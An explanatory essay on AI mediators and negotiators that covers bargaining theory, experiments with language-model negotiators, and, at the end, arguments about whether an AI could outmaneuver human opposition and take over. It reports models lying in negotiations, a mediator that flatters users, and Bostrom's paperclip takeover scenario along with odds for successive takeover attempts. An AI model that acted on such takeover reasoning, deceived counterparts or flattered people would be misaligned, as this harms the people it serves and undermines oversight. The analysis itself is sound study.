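A mediator with money could also promise each company a bonus of 8 if it alone chooses language. Language then becomes the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay. However, this always gives company 1 the better deal, whereas the coin favours each company half the time.

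Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested mediation using results from bargaining games between 13 language models. Two people each pick a model to bargain for them, and the game has only one equilibrium. A mediator that recommended pairs of models, and paid people for following the advice, raised the combined payoff by about 30%. The expected payments were about a tenth of the original combined payoff. Limiting both people to one developer's models raised the combined payoff by 11%, but only if the mediator also removed an outdated model. With that model available, there was a second equilibrium that was worse than the outcome without a mediator, so a mediator that restricts people's choices also needs to check which equilibria the remaining choices allow.

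### Dividing the gain

The coin is an obvious compromise because the two agreements mirror each other. In less symmetrical disputes, the mediator needs a rule for dividing the gain. John Nash proposed one in 1950. If d_A and d_B are what the parties get without a deal, the Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

provided that neither party does worse than with no deal. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

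- It leaves no possible joint gain unused.
- It treats parties in identical positions identically.
- Its choice does not depend on the units in which anyone measures either party's payoffs.
- Its choice stays the same if some of the agreements it did not choose become unavailable.

Suppose A and B divide 100, get nothing without a deal, and care only about the average amount they receive. The solution is 50/50, because 50 × 50 is larger than 40 × 60 or the product for any other split. If B could get 20 elsewhere, B's gain from a deal would be 20 smaller, and the product of their gains would be largest when A receives 40 and B receives 60.

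The rule therefore rewards bargaining strength, which not everyone considers fair. Suppose B has no outside offer and needs money so badly that the first few units matter far more than later ones. If B's payoff is the square root of the amount received, the rule gives A about 67 and B only 33, because B has more to fear from a breakdown.

### Why parties mislead a mediator

These methods assume that the mediator knows what the parties want. If it has to ask them, they may have reason to lie. In the example above, B could gain 10 by inventing an outside offer of 20. A procedure is incentive compatible if no party gains by misstating its preferences.

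The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) uses the sale of a piano to illustrate the difficulty. Erika owns the piano, Peter might buy it, and neither knows how much the other values it. Suppose each reports a value to a mediator. If Peter's report is higher, he buys the piano at the price halfway between the two reports. Erika gains by reporting slightly more than her true value, because she gets a higher price in most sales and loses only those in which Peter's report was barely above her value, which would have earned her almost nothing. For the same reason, Peter gains by reporting less than his true value.

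*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) analyzes this rule when each value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, say $0 to $1,000. In equilibrium, the seller reports two thirds of the true value plus $250, and the buyer reports two thirds of the true value plus about $83. If the piano is worth $400 to Erika and $600 to Peter, she reports $517 and he reports $483, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of $500.

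A sale happens only if the buyer's value is at least $250 higher than the seller's. These sales make up 56% of those that would benefit both people, but they capture 84% of the possible gains because the missed sales are the less valuable ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, without outside money, no other procedure that both parties would willingly join achieves a higher average gain here.

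Their general theorem covers any sale of a single object in which the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap and every value in each range is possible. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

- Neither party gains by misreporting.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider contributes money.
- The sale takes place whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

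The piano sale shows how the conditions conflict. The mediator could remove any reason to lie by making each party's price depend only on the other's report. Peter would pay the $400 Erika reported, and Erika would receive the $600 Peter reported. But someone would have to supply the missing $200, which is the entire gain from the sale. Over all possible values, the subsidy averages about $167 per negotiation, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller average subsidy is enough.

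A more skilful mediator can't escape this limit by adding private conversations or further rounds of offers. Whatever the process, a mediator could get the same results by asking the parties to report their values honestly, working out what they would have done in that process, and carrying out the resulting outcome. Economists call this the revelation principle. So if no procedure based on honest reports can meet all the conditions, no other procedure can either. The theorem assumes that the mediator learns the parties' values only from what they choose to reveal. An AI system that could estimate those values from other evidence, such as past purchases, might do better, but people who expected this would have reason to distort that evidence too.

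For a single object, the problem disappears if an outsider has already fixed the price and the aim is only to trade when both parties are willing at that price. Each party accepts or declines, and lying cannot improve the price. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017) show in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* that the problem returns when there are several units or several kinds of goods.

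A mediator can also use the theory to take advantage of the parties, so equilibrium reasoning is fair only if the mediator's objective is fair. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe how a broker could design a procedure to maximise its own profit. In the piano example, such a broker would allow a sale only if the two values differed by at least $500, which would block three quarters of the worthwhile sales.

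### The case for modelling the parties

A fair proposal helps nobody if one side refuses it, and people do not reliably behave as equilibrium theory predicts. In the game Diplomacy, for example, programs that stayed close to human habits cooperated with people far better than one that had learned an equilibrium on its own. Negotiators also overlook outcomes that both sides would like. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, cite a review of 32 studies in which about one agreement in five missed such an outcome on at least one issue.

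Finding such outcomes requires knowing why people make their demands. Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed a mediator who retold a textbook story about two people quarrelling over an orange. One wants the pulp and the other wants the rind, so both can have everything they need, whereas cutting the orange in half, though seemingly fair, would give each only half of what they want.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) presents a system that gathers this kind of information during pre-mediation, the private conversations a mediator holds with each party before the parties meet. The system uses four language-model modules. One talks with the person, and another estimates 11 features of the person's position, such as priorities, emotional state and competitiveness. A third checks each message before the person sees it, and the last writes a report for a human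 mediator.

In the first experiment, 38 students imagined being in a dispute with roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked with the system and 18 with a human mediator, each for 8 to 10 minutes. The system estimated the students' preferences with a root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error that gives large mistakes extra weight) of 0.61, 36% lower than the human mediators' 0.95. Trust in the mediator rose by about 0.65 points on a five-point scale in both groups.

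The system also flattered students, affirming what they had said in about 37% of its messages, compared with 19% for the human mediators. After talking with the system, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important, by 0.20 points on average, which could make compromise harder. Ratings fell by 0.36 points among those who talked with a human. Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and affirm less. With 22 new students, the affirmation rate fell to 17%, but the rise in trust was smaller and could have been due to chance.

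The study is evidence that a language model can learn what someone wants from a short conversation, at least in a low-stakes exercise where the person has little reason to lie. None of the students went on to negotiate, so the study does not show that better estimates lead to better or fairer agreements.

### Mediators in live disputes

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested mediators that already knew both sides' stated priorities. In each of 164 disputes over a basketball jersey, a person played the seller and a language model played an unhappy customer. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a novice human mediator, and some had none.

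| Mediator | Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | Disputes that ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 38% | 47% |
| Human novice | 7% | 58% |
| None | – | 54% |

The sellers' messages became less negative after the AI mediator spoke, but not after the novices did. However, the differences in how many disputes ended without a deal could easily be due to chance. A mediator that knows what both sides want and suggests trades may still fail if it cannot tell which suggestions they will accept.

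Language models have some ability to recognise when talks are failing. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues had a model read 1,782 past disputes one exchange at a time and rate the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended without a deal and 3.2 in those the parties resolved. These averages overstate how well the model could predict a breakdown, because they include the final messages, when one may already have been obvious. In a separate test, 71 of 106 observers preferred the model's intervention to a novice's, but the disputants never saw either intervention.

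The most successful of these mediators mostly left the contested issue alone. Yang and Nyarko had 344 people negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, a language model then interviewed the buyer and seller separately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The model kept the original price in 73 of the 75 proposals and added terms such as when payment was due and who would handle the transfer. People in the mediated pairs rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without a mediator.

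Honesty became safer once the price was settled. A buyer who needs a domain for a product launch has to hide the deadline while the price is still open, because the seller could hold out for more. After they agree on the price, the buyer can reveal the deadline and ask for a quick transfer. Yang and Nyarko note that adding a mediator does not by itself give rational parties a reason to be honest.

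The study does not establish how much the new terms were worth, because participants reported their own satisfaction and some of the increase may have come from the extra attention. People who expected a second stage might also save easy concessions for it, but the experiment did not test this.

### The Habermas Machine

When a group has to agree on a text, a mediator can use predicted responses to choose the wording. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) introduced the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for groups with differing opinions. It works as follows:

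1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements.
3. Another model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule and shows the group the winner or a few of the top drafts.
5. Participants criticise the leading statement, and the system repeats the process to revise it.

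*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a simulated election. Researchers removed parts of the system to test their effects and found that the election contributed most to the group's approval of the statements.

The experiments had 5,734 participants in all. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, people preferred the AI statements to human mediators' statements in 56% of cases, a modest margin. Disagreement fell after AI-mediated discussions but not after unmediated ones.

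The voting rule uses rankings because people can exaggerate how strongly they feel. Suppose two people each give statement X 6 points and statement Y 5, and a third gives X 4 and Y 5. X wins by 16 points to 15. If the third person instead claims to value X at 1 and Y at 10, Y wins by 20 to 13. With rankings, X wins two to one in both cases. With three or more options, though, a voter can still sometimes gain by falsely ranking a strong rival last.

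The fairness of the result also depends on how accurately the model predicts people's votes. Tessler and colleagues warn that a model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views, so that the simulated election counts votes they would not have cast. Even if people can inspect the voting rule, they may not be able to see how the model made its predictions.

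Proposed successors would involve more people. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into tables of ten, finding common ground at each table and then combining the tables' statements in stages. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives would deliberate for people who do not have time to keep reading and replying. A representative would need a good model of its person's views, so errors could matter even more than in the Habermas Machine.

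*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the scholar Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views in discussion. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that, in large groups, a system rewarded for approval could produce bland statements with little content.

### Dividing 100 with a stubborn party

In a dispute over money, choosing the proposal that both sides are most likely to accept can shift the terms towards whoever is harder to please. Suppose again that A and B divide 100 and get nothing without a deal. The mediator knows that A accepts 30 or more. B always accepts 60 or more but refuses lower offers half the time.

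| Proposal | Chance of a deal | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for A, 50 for B | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 40 for A, 60 for B | 100% | 40 | 60 |
| 30 for A, 70 for B | 100% | 30 | 70 |

Proposing 40/60 instead of 50/50 gives A an extra 15 on average and B an extra 35. It also gives the highest product of average gains, so a mediator that applied Nash's formula to the predicted responses would choose it. Supporters of this proposal can argue that A would suffer much of the loss if the mediator insisted on equality.

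A's benefit depends on the accuracy of the mediator's model of B. If B accepts an equal split with probability q, proposing it gives A an average of 50q, which is more than the 40 A gets from a 40/60 split when q is above 0.8. If the mediator estimated q at 0.5 when it was really 0.9, it would propose 40/60, and A would get 5 less on average than from proposing an equal split.

Even with a perfect model, the proposal rewards stubbornness. B gets more than half only because B would refuse half. If A notices this and also learns to demand 60, the two demands add up to 120 and there is no deal.

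The parties are then playing a game created by the mediator's rule. Suppose each can be flexible or insist on 60. If both are flexible, they get 50 each. If only one insists, that party gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both insist, they get nothing. In one equilibrium A always insists and B is always flexible, and in another the roles are reversed. In a third, each insists a fifth of the time. Insisting then earns an average of 60 × 0.8 = 48, and being flexible earns 50 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2 = 48. Talks fail 4% of the time, and both parties average less than the 50 they would get if both were always flexible.

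If the mediator always proposes 50/50, B has a reason to stop refusing, because B averages 25 by refusing half the time and would get 50 by always accepting. A averages 15 less per round than under 40/60 while B is still refusing, and gets 10 more per round once B has stopped. If B took four rounds to stop refusing, A would break even after six more.

In a single dispute B has no time to learn, so the argument for 40/60 is stronger. But an AI mediator might apply the same rule to thousands of disputes. People could then learn from one another that refusing benefits them, even if each used the mediator only once.

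B's reason for refusing also matters. If B really could get 20 elsewhere, the Nash bargaining solution would give B 60, so a fair mediator might propose a different split. If B is bluffing, the mediator might hold firm at 50/50, and if B wrongly believes that A is hiding money, the mediator might provide better information. A model that predicts only whether B will accept can't distinguish these cases.

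### Which uses of a model are fair

One useful test is to swap the parties' levels of stubbornness while keeping their interests and outside options the same. In the division of 100, the mediator that accommodates B would switch from 40/60 to 60/40, so its terms depend on who is more stubborn. In the story of the orange, the same person would still get the pulp.

By this test, a mediator can fairly model what each side wants in order to find trades that benefit both. It can also predict their responses to decide when to speak, how to explain an idea, or which of several equally fair proposals to make. For instance, if B would rather receive 50 now and A doesn't mind waiting, paying B first makes a deal more likely without changing either share.

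Using a model to find out how far someone would give way, and then setting the terms accordingly, fails the test. The 30/70 proposal does this to A. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest, as one possible safeguard, requiring that nobody lose from mediation, but that would not prevent this, because A still prefers 30 to nothing.

Persuasion can be fair or unfair depending on how the mediator uses it. Thirteen of the mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed hold private meetings during a dispute to ask questions that would be awkward in front of the other side. One mediator asks, "Could you actually pay this?", which can save someone from an agreement they can't keep. In the same meeting, a mediator could exaggerate the risk of a breakdown to make A accept 30. Bergen and Kraus's system estimates a person's emotional state, which could likewise help a mediator calm that person or choose the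 moment when they are most likely to give in.

The 40/60 proposal is the hardest case, since it favours B, the stubborn party, but leaves both better off on average than 50/50 does. The mediator could let A choose between a safe 40 and a risky 50. That respects A's judgement, but it reveals information that B may have shared in confidence, and it still gives B a reason to seem stubborn.

The mediator's employer may also have a preference. Garcia Ayala and colleagues point out that an AI system helping with mediation would have to decide whether to prioritise the values of the parties, the mediators, the host institution or the paying client. An institution that judged its mediators by how many deals they reached would favour 40/60 in every such dispute.

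### Whether disclosing the rule settles it

If a mediator publishes its rule, the parties can check whether it treats them equally and decide whether to take part. They can also exploit the rule. Erika and Peter misreport because they both know that the piano will sell at the halfway price. In the division of 100, if the mediator announced that it accommodates refusals, both parties would learn that they could gain by refusing.

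Keeping the rule secret won't work for long, because people can infer it from its results. Until they do, A can't know that B's stubbornness caused the unequal offer, so A can't object on those grounds.

A better approach is to choose a rule that still works once everyone knows it. The coin toss between the two communication formats works because each company would follow the recommendation even knowing the odds. A promise to propose 50/50 whatever the parties demand also works, because neither party can get a better offer by appearing stubborn. An AI mediator would need equilibrium reasoning to find such rules, and could then use models of the parties to look for joint gains within those rules.

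The parties would also need to know what the mediator has inferred about them. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. This would help people whose rankings the model got wrong, but it would also give others a new chance to misstate their preferences.

Openness may reduce participation too. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. Bergen and Kraus told their system not to mention being an AI when it introduced itself, but to admit it if asked. This may make the conversation more natural, but people who think they are talking to a human cannot properly judge how the mediator will use what they say.

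Keeping to a disclosed rule can hurt a party that is willing to compromise. If a mediator has promised to propose 50/50 and B refuses, it has to let the talks fail, and A gets nothing despite being willing to accept 30. If the mediator makes an exception for A's sake, future parties will learn that refusing works.

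## Whether knowing what the other side wants brings an advantage

A mediator that knows what each party wants has much of the information needed to exploit them. Bergen and Kraus's system could learn some of this information from a short conversation. People disagree about whether exploiting a party takes any skill that mediating does not.

One view is that modelling the other side is the hard part of both mediation and exploitation, and that a mediator and an exploiter differ only in their objectives. Poker supports this view, because a program can compute a best response quickly once it has an accurate opponent model. If the view is right, a good mediator could become a good exploiter as soon as someone instructed it to.

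The other view is that profiting from this knowledge takes a separate skill. In poker, a player can calculate a best response directly from a model that predicts the opponent's actions. But a negotiator who knows the other side's preferences still doesn't know which offers they will accept, and has to decide what to demand, what to concede and when to refuse.

Suppose a premium interior costs a car dealer 1 unit to fit and is worth 5 to the buyer. A dealer who learns how much the buyer values it could fit it and add 4 to the price, gaining 3 and leaving the buyer with a gain of 1. If the dealer includes it for free, the dealer loses 1 and the buyer gains 5. The joint gain is 4 in both cases, so a higher joint payoff shows that the dealer used the information but not who profited from it.

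### Predicting moves in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who can predict the opponent's next move knows how to beat it. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares four language models, which played 300-round games against 15 simple programs, with 411 people who had played the same programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against programs with fixed rules. People eventually won about as often, but the models found the patterns sooner. A smaller model, GPT OSS 120B, did worse than people.

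To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and refines computer code, to find short programs that predicted each player's moves. The program that best described people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models kept separate counts for each previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 was even more detailed.

Suppose an opponent usually plays whatever beats their own last move, such as paper after rock. Each move comes up a third of the time, so simple counts suggest uniform play. Separate counts for each previous move show that paper follows rock nine times in ten. People can still learn to beat this opponent, because the program that describes their play also tracks which replies have worked in similar situations. But these programs only describe behaviour, and neither people nor language models necessarily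 make decisions this way.

Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, separated finding a pattern from using it. They built an agent on GPT-4o that formed theories about its opponent and tested them against the opponent's moves. Two of its seven opponents chose each move according to whether they had just won, lost or tied, and the agent did only slightly better than chance against them. When the researchers told it the opponent's rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven opponents, including these two, so finding the rule had been the main difficulty.

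The seventh opponent followed a rule with nine conditions, and the agent failed to exploit it even with a full description of the rule. Applying knowledge can therefore be difficult even in a very simple game.

A negotiation is also harder because the other side reacts. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, both people and models did worse against programs that adapted to them. The researchers warn that models this good at prediction might outmanoeuvre people in negotiations, but they did not test negotiation.

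### The ten-term car sale

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing the other side's preferences helps in a negotiation. Two copies of the language model Qwen3-235B bargained over a car. They had to settle ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, servicing and accessories. Each side had its own private weights for these terms. A score of 0 meant a contract no better than walking away, and 1 meant the side's ideal contract.

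Across four conditions, neither side, only the buyer, only the seller, or both sides received a ranked list of the other side's preferences. Each condition had 100 negotiations with randomly drawn weights. The table gives the average scores.

| Who received the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Joint score | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
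| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

The joint score rose from 1.096 when neither side knew what the other wanted to 1.148 when both did. But informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. Informing only the buyer made little difference to either score.

The seller's loss might be due to chance, although the buyer's gain is too large for that. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by only 0.016. The safer conclusion is only that the information did not help the seller.

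The scores also leave out failed negotiations, which were most common when only the seller was informed. If each failure counts as 0, informing the Qwen seller lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's only from 0.57 to 0.56. With DeepSeek-R1, failures did not increase, and the buyer still comes out ahead on this calculation.

### Concessions without a return

In their written reasoning, the informed seller models increasingly named the other side's priorities, and by the middle of the negotiation they were right more than 70% of the time. Since they already had the list of those priorities, this mainly shows that they took it into account.

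Cosentino and colleagues then compared each offer with the same side's previous one, using two measures:

concession = Σ_f max(0, d_f × Δ_f)

own gain = (1/K) × Σ_k sign(θ_k) × Δ_k

Here Δ is the change in a term on a scale from 0 to 1, and d_f is the direction, +1 or −1, in which the negotiator thinks the other side wants term f to move. The second sum covers the negotiator's own K most important terms, and θ_k is the weight of each. If a seller thinks the buyer wants a higher trade-in value and raises it by 0.2, the concession is 0.2. Suppose the seller's two most important terms are price and delivery. If the same offer also raises the price by 0.1, the own gain is 0.05. If it changes only the trade-in value, the own gain is 0.

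Negotiators who made a concession usually gained almost nothing from it or lost by it. With Qwen, they gained least when only their side had the list of what the other side wanted. Sellers tended to offer what they believed buyers wanted, while Qwen's buyers held back what they believed sellers wanted. When the two sides preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or servicing, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a higher price for it. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

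Own gain can be negative even when a negotiator bargains well. Someone who opens with an extreme demand and slowly concedes has a negative own gain on most turns, because each offer is worse for them than the last. The final scores are therefore better evidence that the sellers bargained badly.

Cosentino and colleagues also required both sides to name something to give and something to demand before every offer. This did not make the agreements more efficient, and among informed Qwen negotiators the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, though the difference could be due to chance. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller replied by offering accessories and asking to lower the trade-in back to $5,000, so the two sides got no closer even though each proposal was reasonable on its own.

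### Stronger models with exact information

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and instructed them to maximise their own gains. In one experiment, two copies of a model traded two kinds of goods. They knew either which good the other side preferred or exactly how much it valued each.

An example with values from the experiment shows why exact information matters. A has three units of wood and one of stone, and values wood at 45 and stone at 55. B has one unit of wood and three of stone, and values wood at 95 and stone at 5.

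| Trade | A gains | B gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives three wood for three stone | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| A gives one wood for three stone | 120 | 80 | 200 |

If A knows only that B prefers wood, A cannot tell whether B would accept the second trade. If A knows B's exact values, A knows that B would still gain 80 and can demand that trade. A then gains 90 more, but B gains 190 less.

GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers of this kind when it had exact values. In markets where the second player had more to gain from them, they rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second player's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, and the first player's fell by 22.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 shifted gains in the same direction. Unlike the car sellers, these models used their knowledge to profit at the other side's expense.

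The effect of giving players exact values varied by model. Both sides gained more with exact values when the players were copies of Claude Sonnet 5 or Grok 4.3. Erdogan and colleagues gave the values to both players, so their experiment does not show what one player gains by knowing more than the other.

The value of information also depends on bargaining position. In a second experiment, a buyer and a seller negotiated a single price. When they could exchange only two messages, the first player made an offer and the second could only accept or refuse it. With exact information, the share of the gain that GPT-5.1 sellers captured rose from 68.8% to 97.3% when they made the offer, but fell from 27.4% to 0.4% when they received it. When only one side had exact information, an informed player who moved second could still end up with less than the uninformed player.

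Demanding more did not always increase profits. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, exact information led sellers to raise their asking prices whichever model was playing. With Claude Opus 5.5, bids and asking prices moved so far apart that the players realised only 64.1% of the possible gains, down from 94.6%. They lost profitable trades by demanding too much, the opposite of the car sellers' mistake.

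Erdogan and colleagues also tested mediation with four of the models. They instructed a third copy of the same model to propose trades that maximised the total gain, and each trade took place only if both players accepted it. With exact information, the mediator achieved almost the maximum. When the players negotiated directly, however, exact information led to lower total gains than rankings did. This contrast supports the view that the objective matters most, although the researchers also changed the negotiating procedure.

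### Bargaining against people

Frontier models can also bargain successfully against trained people. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used exercises from a business-school negotiation course. In 68 completed negotiations with students over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the available gain. The students always played the seller, so some of GPT-5's advantage may have come from its role as the buyer.

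In a second exercise, a recruiter and a job candidate had to agree on seven issues. The students had just received coaching for this kind of negotiation and took 53.8% of the gain across 40 deals. The difference between them and GPT-5 could be due to chance. The result rules out a large advantage for the students, but 40 deals are too few to show that the two were equally good.

*PieArena* also tested an add-on that tracks the other side's preferences and plans tactics. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 negotiated a job offer, the add-on raised their joint gain from 80% to 90% of the maximum. GPT-5 reached 96% without the add-on and improved by only one point with it, which could be chance. Pairs of students averaged 87%. Because the add-on does both jobs, the test does not show whether tracking preferences or planning tactics helped Claude Opus 4.5.

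The study did not vary how much GPT-5 knew about the students, so its success may have come from firm bargaining instead of a good model of them. The poker matches between language models leave the same uncertainty. Deception may also have helped, since models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share when they negotiated with one another.

A system that bargains well can leave much of the gain to others. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player had coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew the others' values. They took turns proposing a swap, which the other two could accept or decline.

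Each person played three games with help from the same system, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and took a different role in each game. As an advisor it suggested actions, as a coach it commented on the person's own plan, and as a delegate it acted for them. People could choose each turn whether to use the help. In an earlier experiment without AI, groups had achieved 53.7% of the maximum joint gain. Access to the delegate raised that share by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor.

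People who never used the delegate to make an offer also seemed to benefit when their group had access to it. They averaged 21.8% of the maximum joint gain each, compared with 17.9% for people in the earlier experiment and 20.1% for those who used it. But neither the groups' improvement nor the non-users' was statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. People also chose whether to use the delegate, so users and non-users may have differed in other ways.

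The delegate tended to propose larger, less even swaps than people did. Among accepted offers, its swaps gave more to the recipient and slightly less to the person it represented. The delegate may have been too generous, but this could also be good strategy, since an offer earns nothing unless someone accepts it. The experiment does not show whether the delegate could have earned more by demanding more.

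### Inability or accommodation

A negotiator that knows what the other side wants but fails to profit from it may be unable to work out a profitable offer, or it may be able to but concede out of habit. Training language models to be helpful and agreeable could produce such a habit.

The rock-paper-scissors results mainly concern skill, because each player is trying to win and has no agreement to preserve. The auction results also suggest a lack of skill, since the players demanded more but misjudged how much the market would bear. GPT-5's success over price shows that at least one model can be both skilled and firm.

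The car sale is harder to classify. The prompts instructed both sides to maximise their own outcomes, and informed negotiators to leave the other side just enough to accept. They also said that "Making a deal is important!" and that any deal better than walking away was better than none. The sellers may have conceded partly because of these instructions. But the same Qwen model, under the same general instructions, conceded as a seller and resisted conceding as a buyer. A lack of ability does not easily explain this difference, but a learned habit of treating buyers as customers could. DeepSeek-R1, however, conceded in both roles.

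Other tests also suggest that models tend to accommodate the other side. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models. Buyers that conceded quickly captured the smallest share of the gain and also closed the fewest deals. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards agreeableness, but they did not compare models with and without that training. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found in 9,840 supply-chain negotiations that more capable models created more value, but how that value was divided depended on which company had developed the model. This too suggests that a model's firmness depends on how developers train it as well as how capable it is.

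Training can certainly make a model a tougher negotiator. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a small Qwen model to buy products from another language model. If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price, the reward for a deal was

(B − P) / |B − C|

The buyer earned 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget. Training raised its average reward from 0.01 to 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4. In one example with a budget of $56, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and offered the full $56 on its second turn. After training, it opened at $10 and bought the product for $30.

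The order in which the buyer improved suggests that accommodation was only part of the problem. Its opening offers fell sharply in the first 12 training steps, but sellers then began to refuse and fewer deals closed. It learned only later to open low and still close about 90% of possible deals. The early change may have removed a habit of giving way, but the buyer needed more training to close deals while bargaining firmly. Neither side knew the other's limit, so the experiment does not show whether training would help a model use such knowledge.

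### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could repeat the car sale with a scripted buyer that accepts any contract above a fixed score. They could then calculate the most profitable contract for the seller and measure how close each version of a language model came to it. One model would take part in three ways:

- as an ordinary seller, without the instruction that making a deal is important
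- as an adviser that reads the same conversation and chooses the seller's most profitable next offer, but never speaks to the buyer
- as a seller that has had brief training in holding firm, using only negotiations in which it knew nothing about the other side's preferences.

Each version would play with and without the list of the buyer's preferences. If the adviser chose profitable offers that the ordinary seller did not make, the seller's problem would be that it accommodates the buyer. If the adviser also chose badly, the model would lack the skill to choose profitable offers.

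Comparing the trained seller's profits with and without the list provides a second test. If training increased the benefit of having the list, the model could probably use the information before training but had been making concessions. If training raised profits equally in both cases, the model would have become a tougher negotiator but no better at using what it knew.

Why a mediator bargains poorly would matter to anyone who relies on that weakness as a safeguard. If the cause is accommodation, new instructions or a little training might turn the mediator into an exploiter.

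## What kind of planning outmaneuvering human opposition would need

A negotiator deals with one other party, under rules that both accept. Writers on AI risk ask more broadly whether an advanced AI system could achieve something that many people, companies and governments were trying to prevent. Their answers depend partly on what kind of planning they think this would need.

One view is that general planning strength is enough to outmaneuver human opponents. Libratus beat four poker specialists without modelling any of them, and a chess program can beat a grandmaster without knowing the grandmaster's habits. On this view, a system that plans much better than people do could also find strong moves against anyone, and modelling particular opponents would add little.

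Others think a planner would need models of people. Libratus could play without modeling its opponents because two-player poker is a zero-sum game with fixed rules, so one strategy is safe against everybody. A real conflict has many parties whose interests partly overlap, and they can make moves that nobody has listed in advance, so nobody can fully describe the game, let alone compute its equilibrium. Even in Diplomacy, which has fixed rules, a program that learned only from self-play scored below average against people. A planner would therefore have to predict who would resist, who would cooperate and who would stay out of the way.

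A third group thinks that relying on such predictions is risky for the exploiter. People adapt, share what they learn and change the rules, so a model of their past behavior may become wrong as soon as a system acts on it. KataGo had to keep playing Go while an adversary exploited it, but a company can switch a system off and a government can ban it.

### What the takeover arguments assume

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* comes closest to the view that general strength is enough. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that Bostrom's case, like much of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk, depends on the very strong assumption that some AI systems could take over the world very easily, with a high chance of success and by many different methods. One of Bostrom's examples is a system told to make at least one paperclip,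 which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith points out that this plan makes sense only if taking over requires almost no effort.

The number of methods matters as much as their quality. Suppose each method has a 50% chance of working, independently of the others. A system that could try four in turn would succeed 94% of the time. But if the first failure alerted people and they blocked the rest, its chance of success would stay at 50%.

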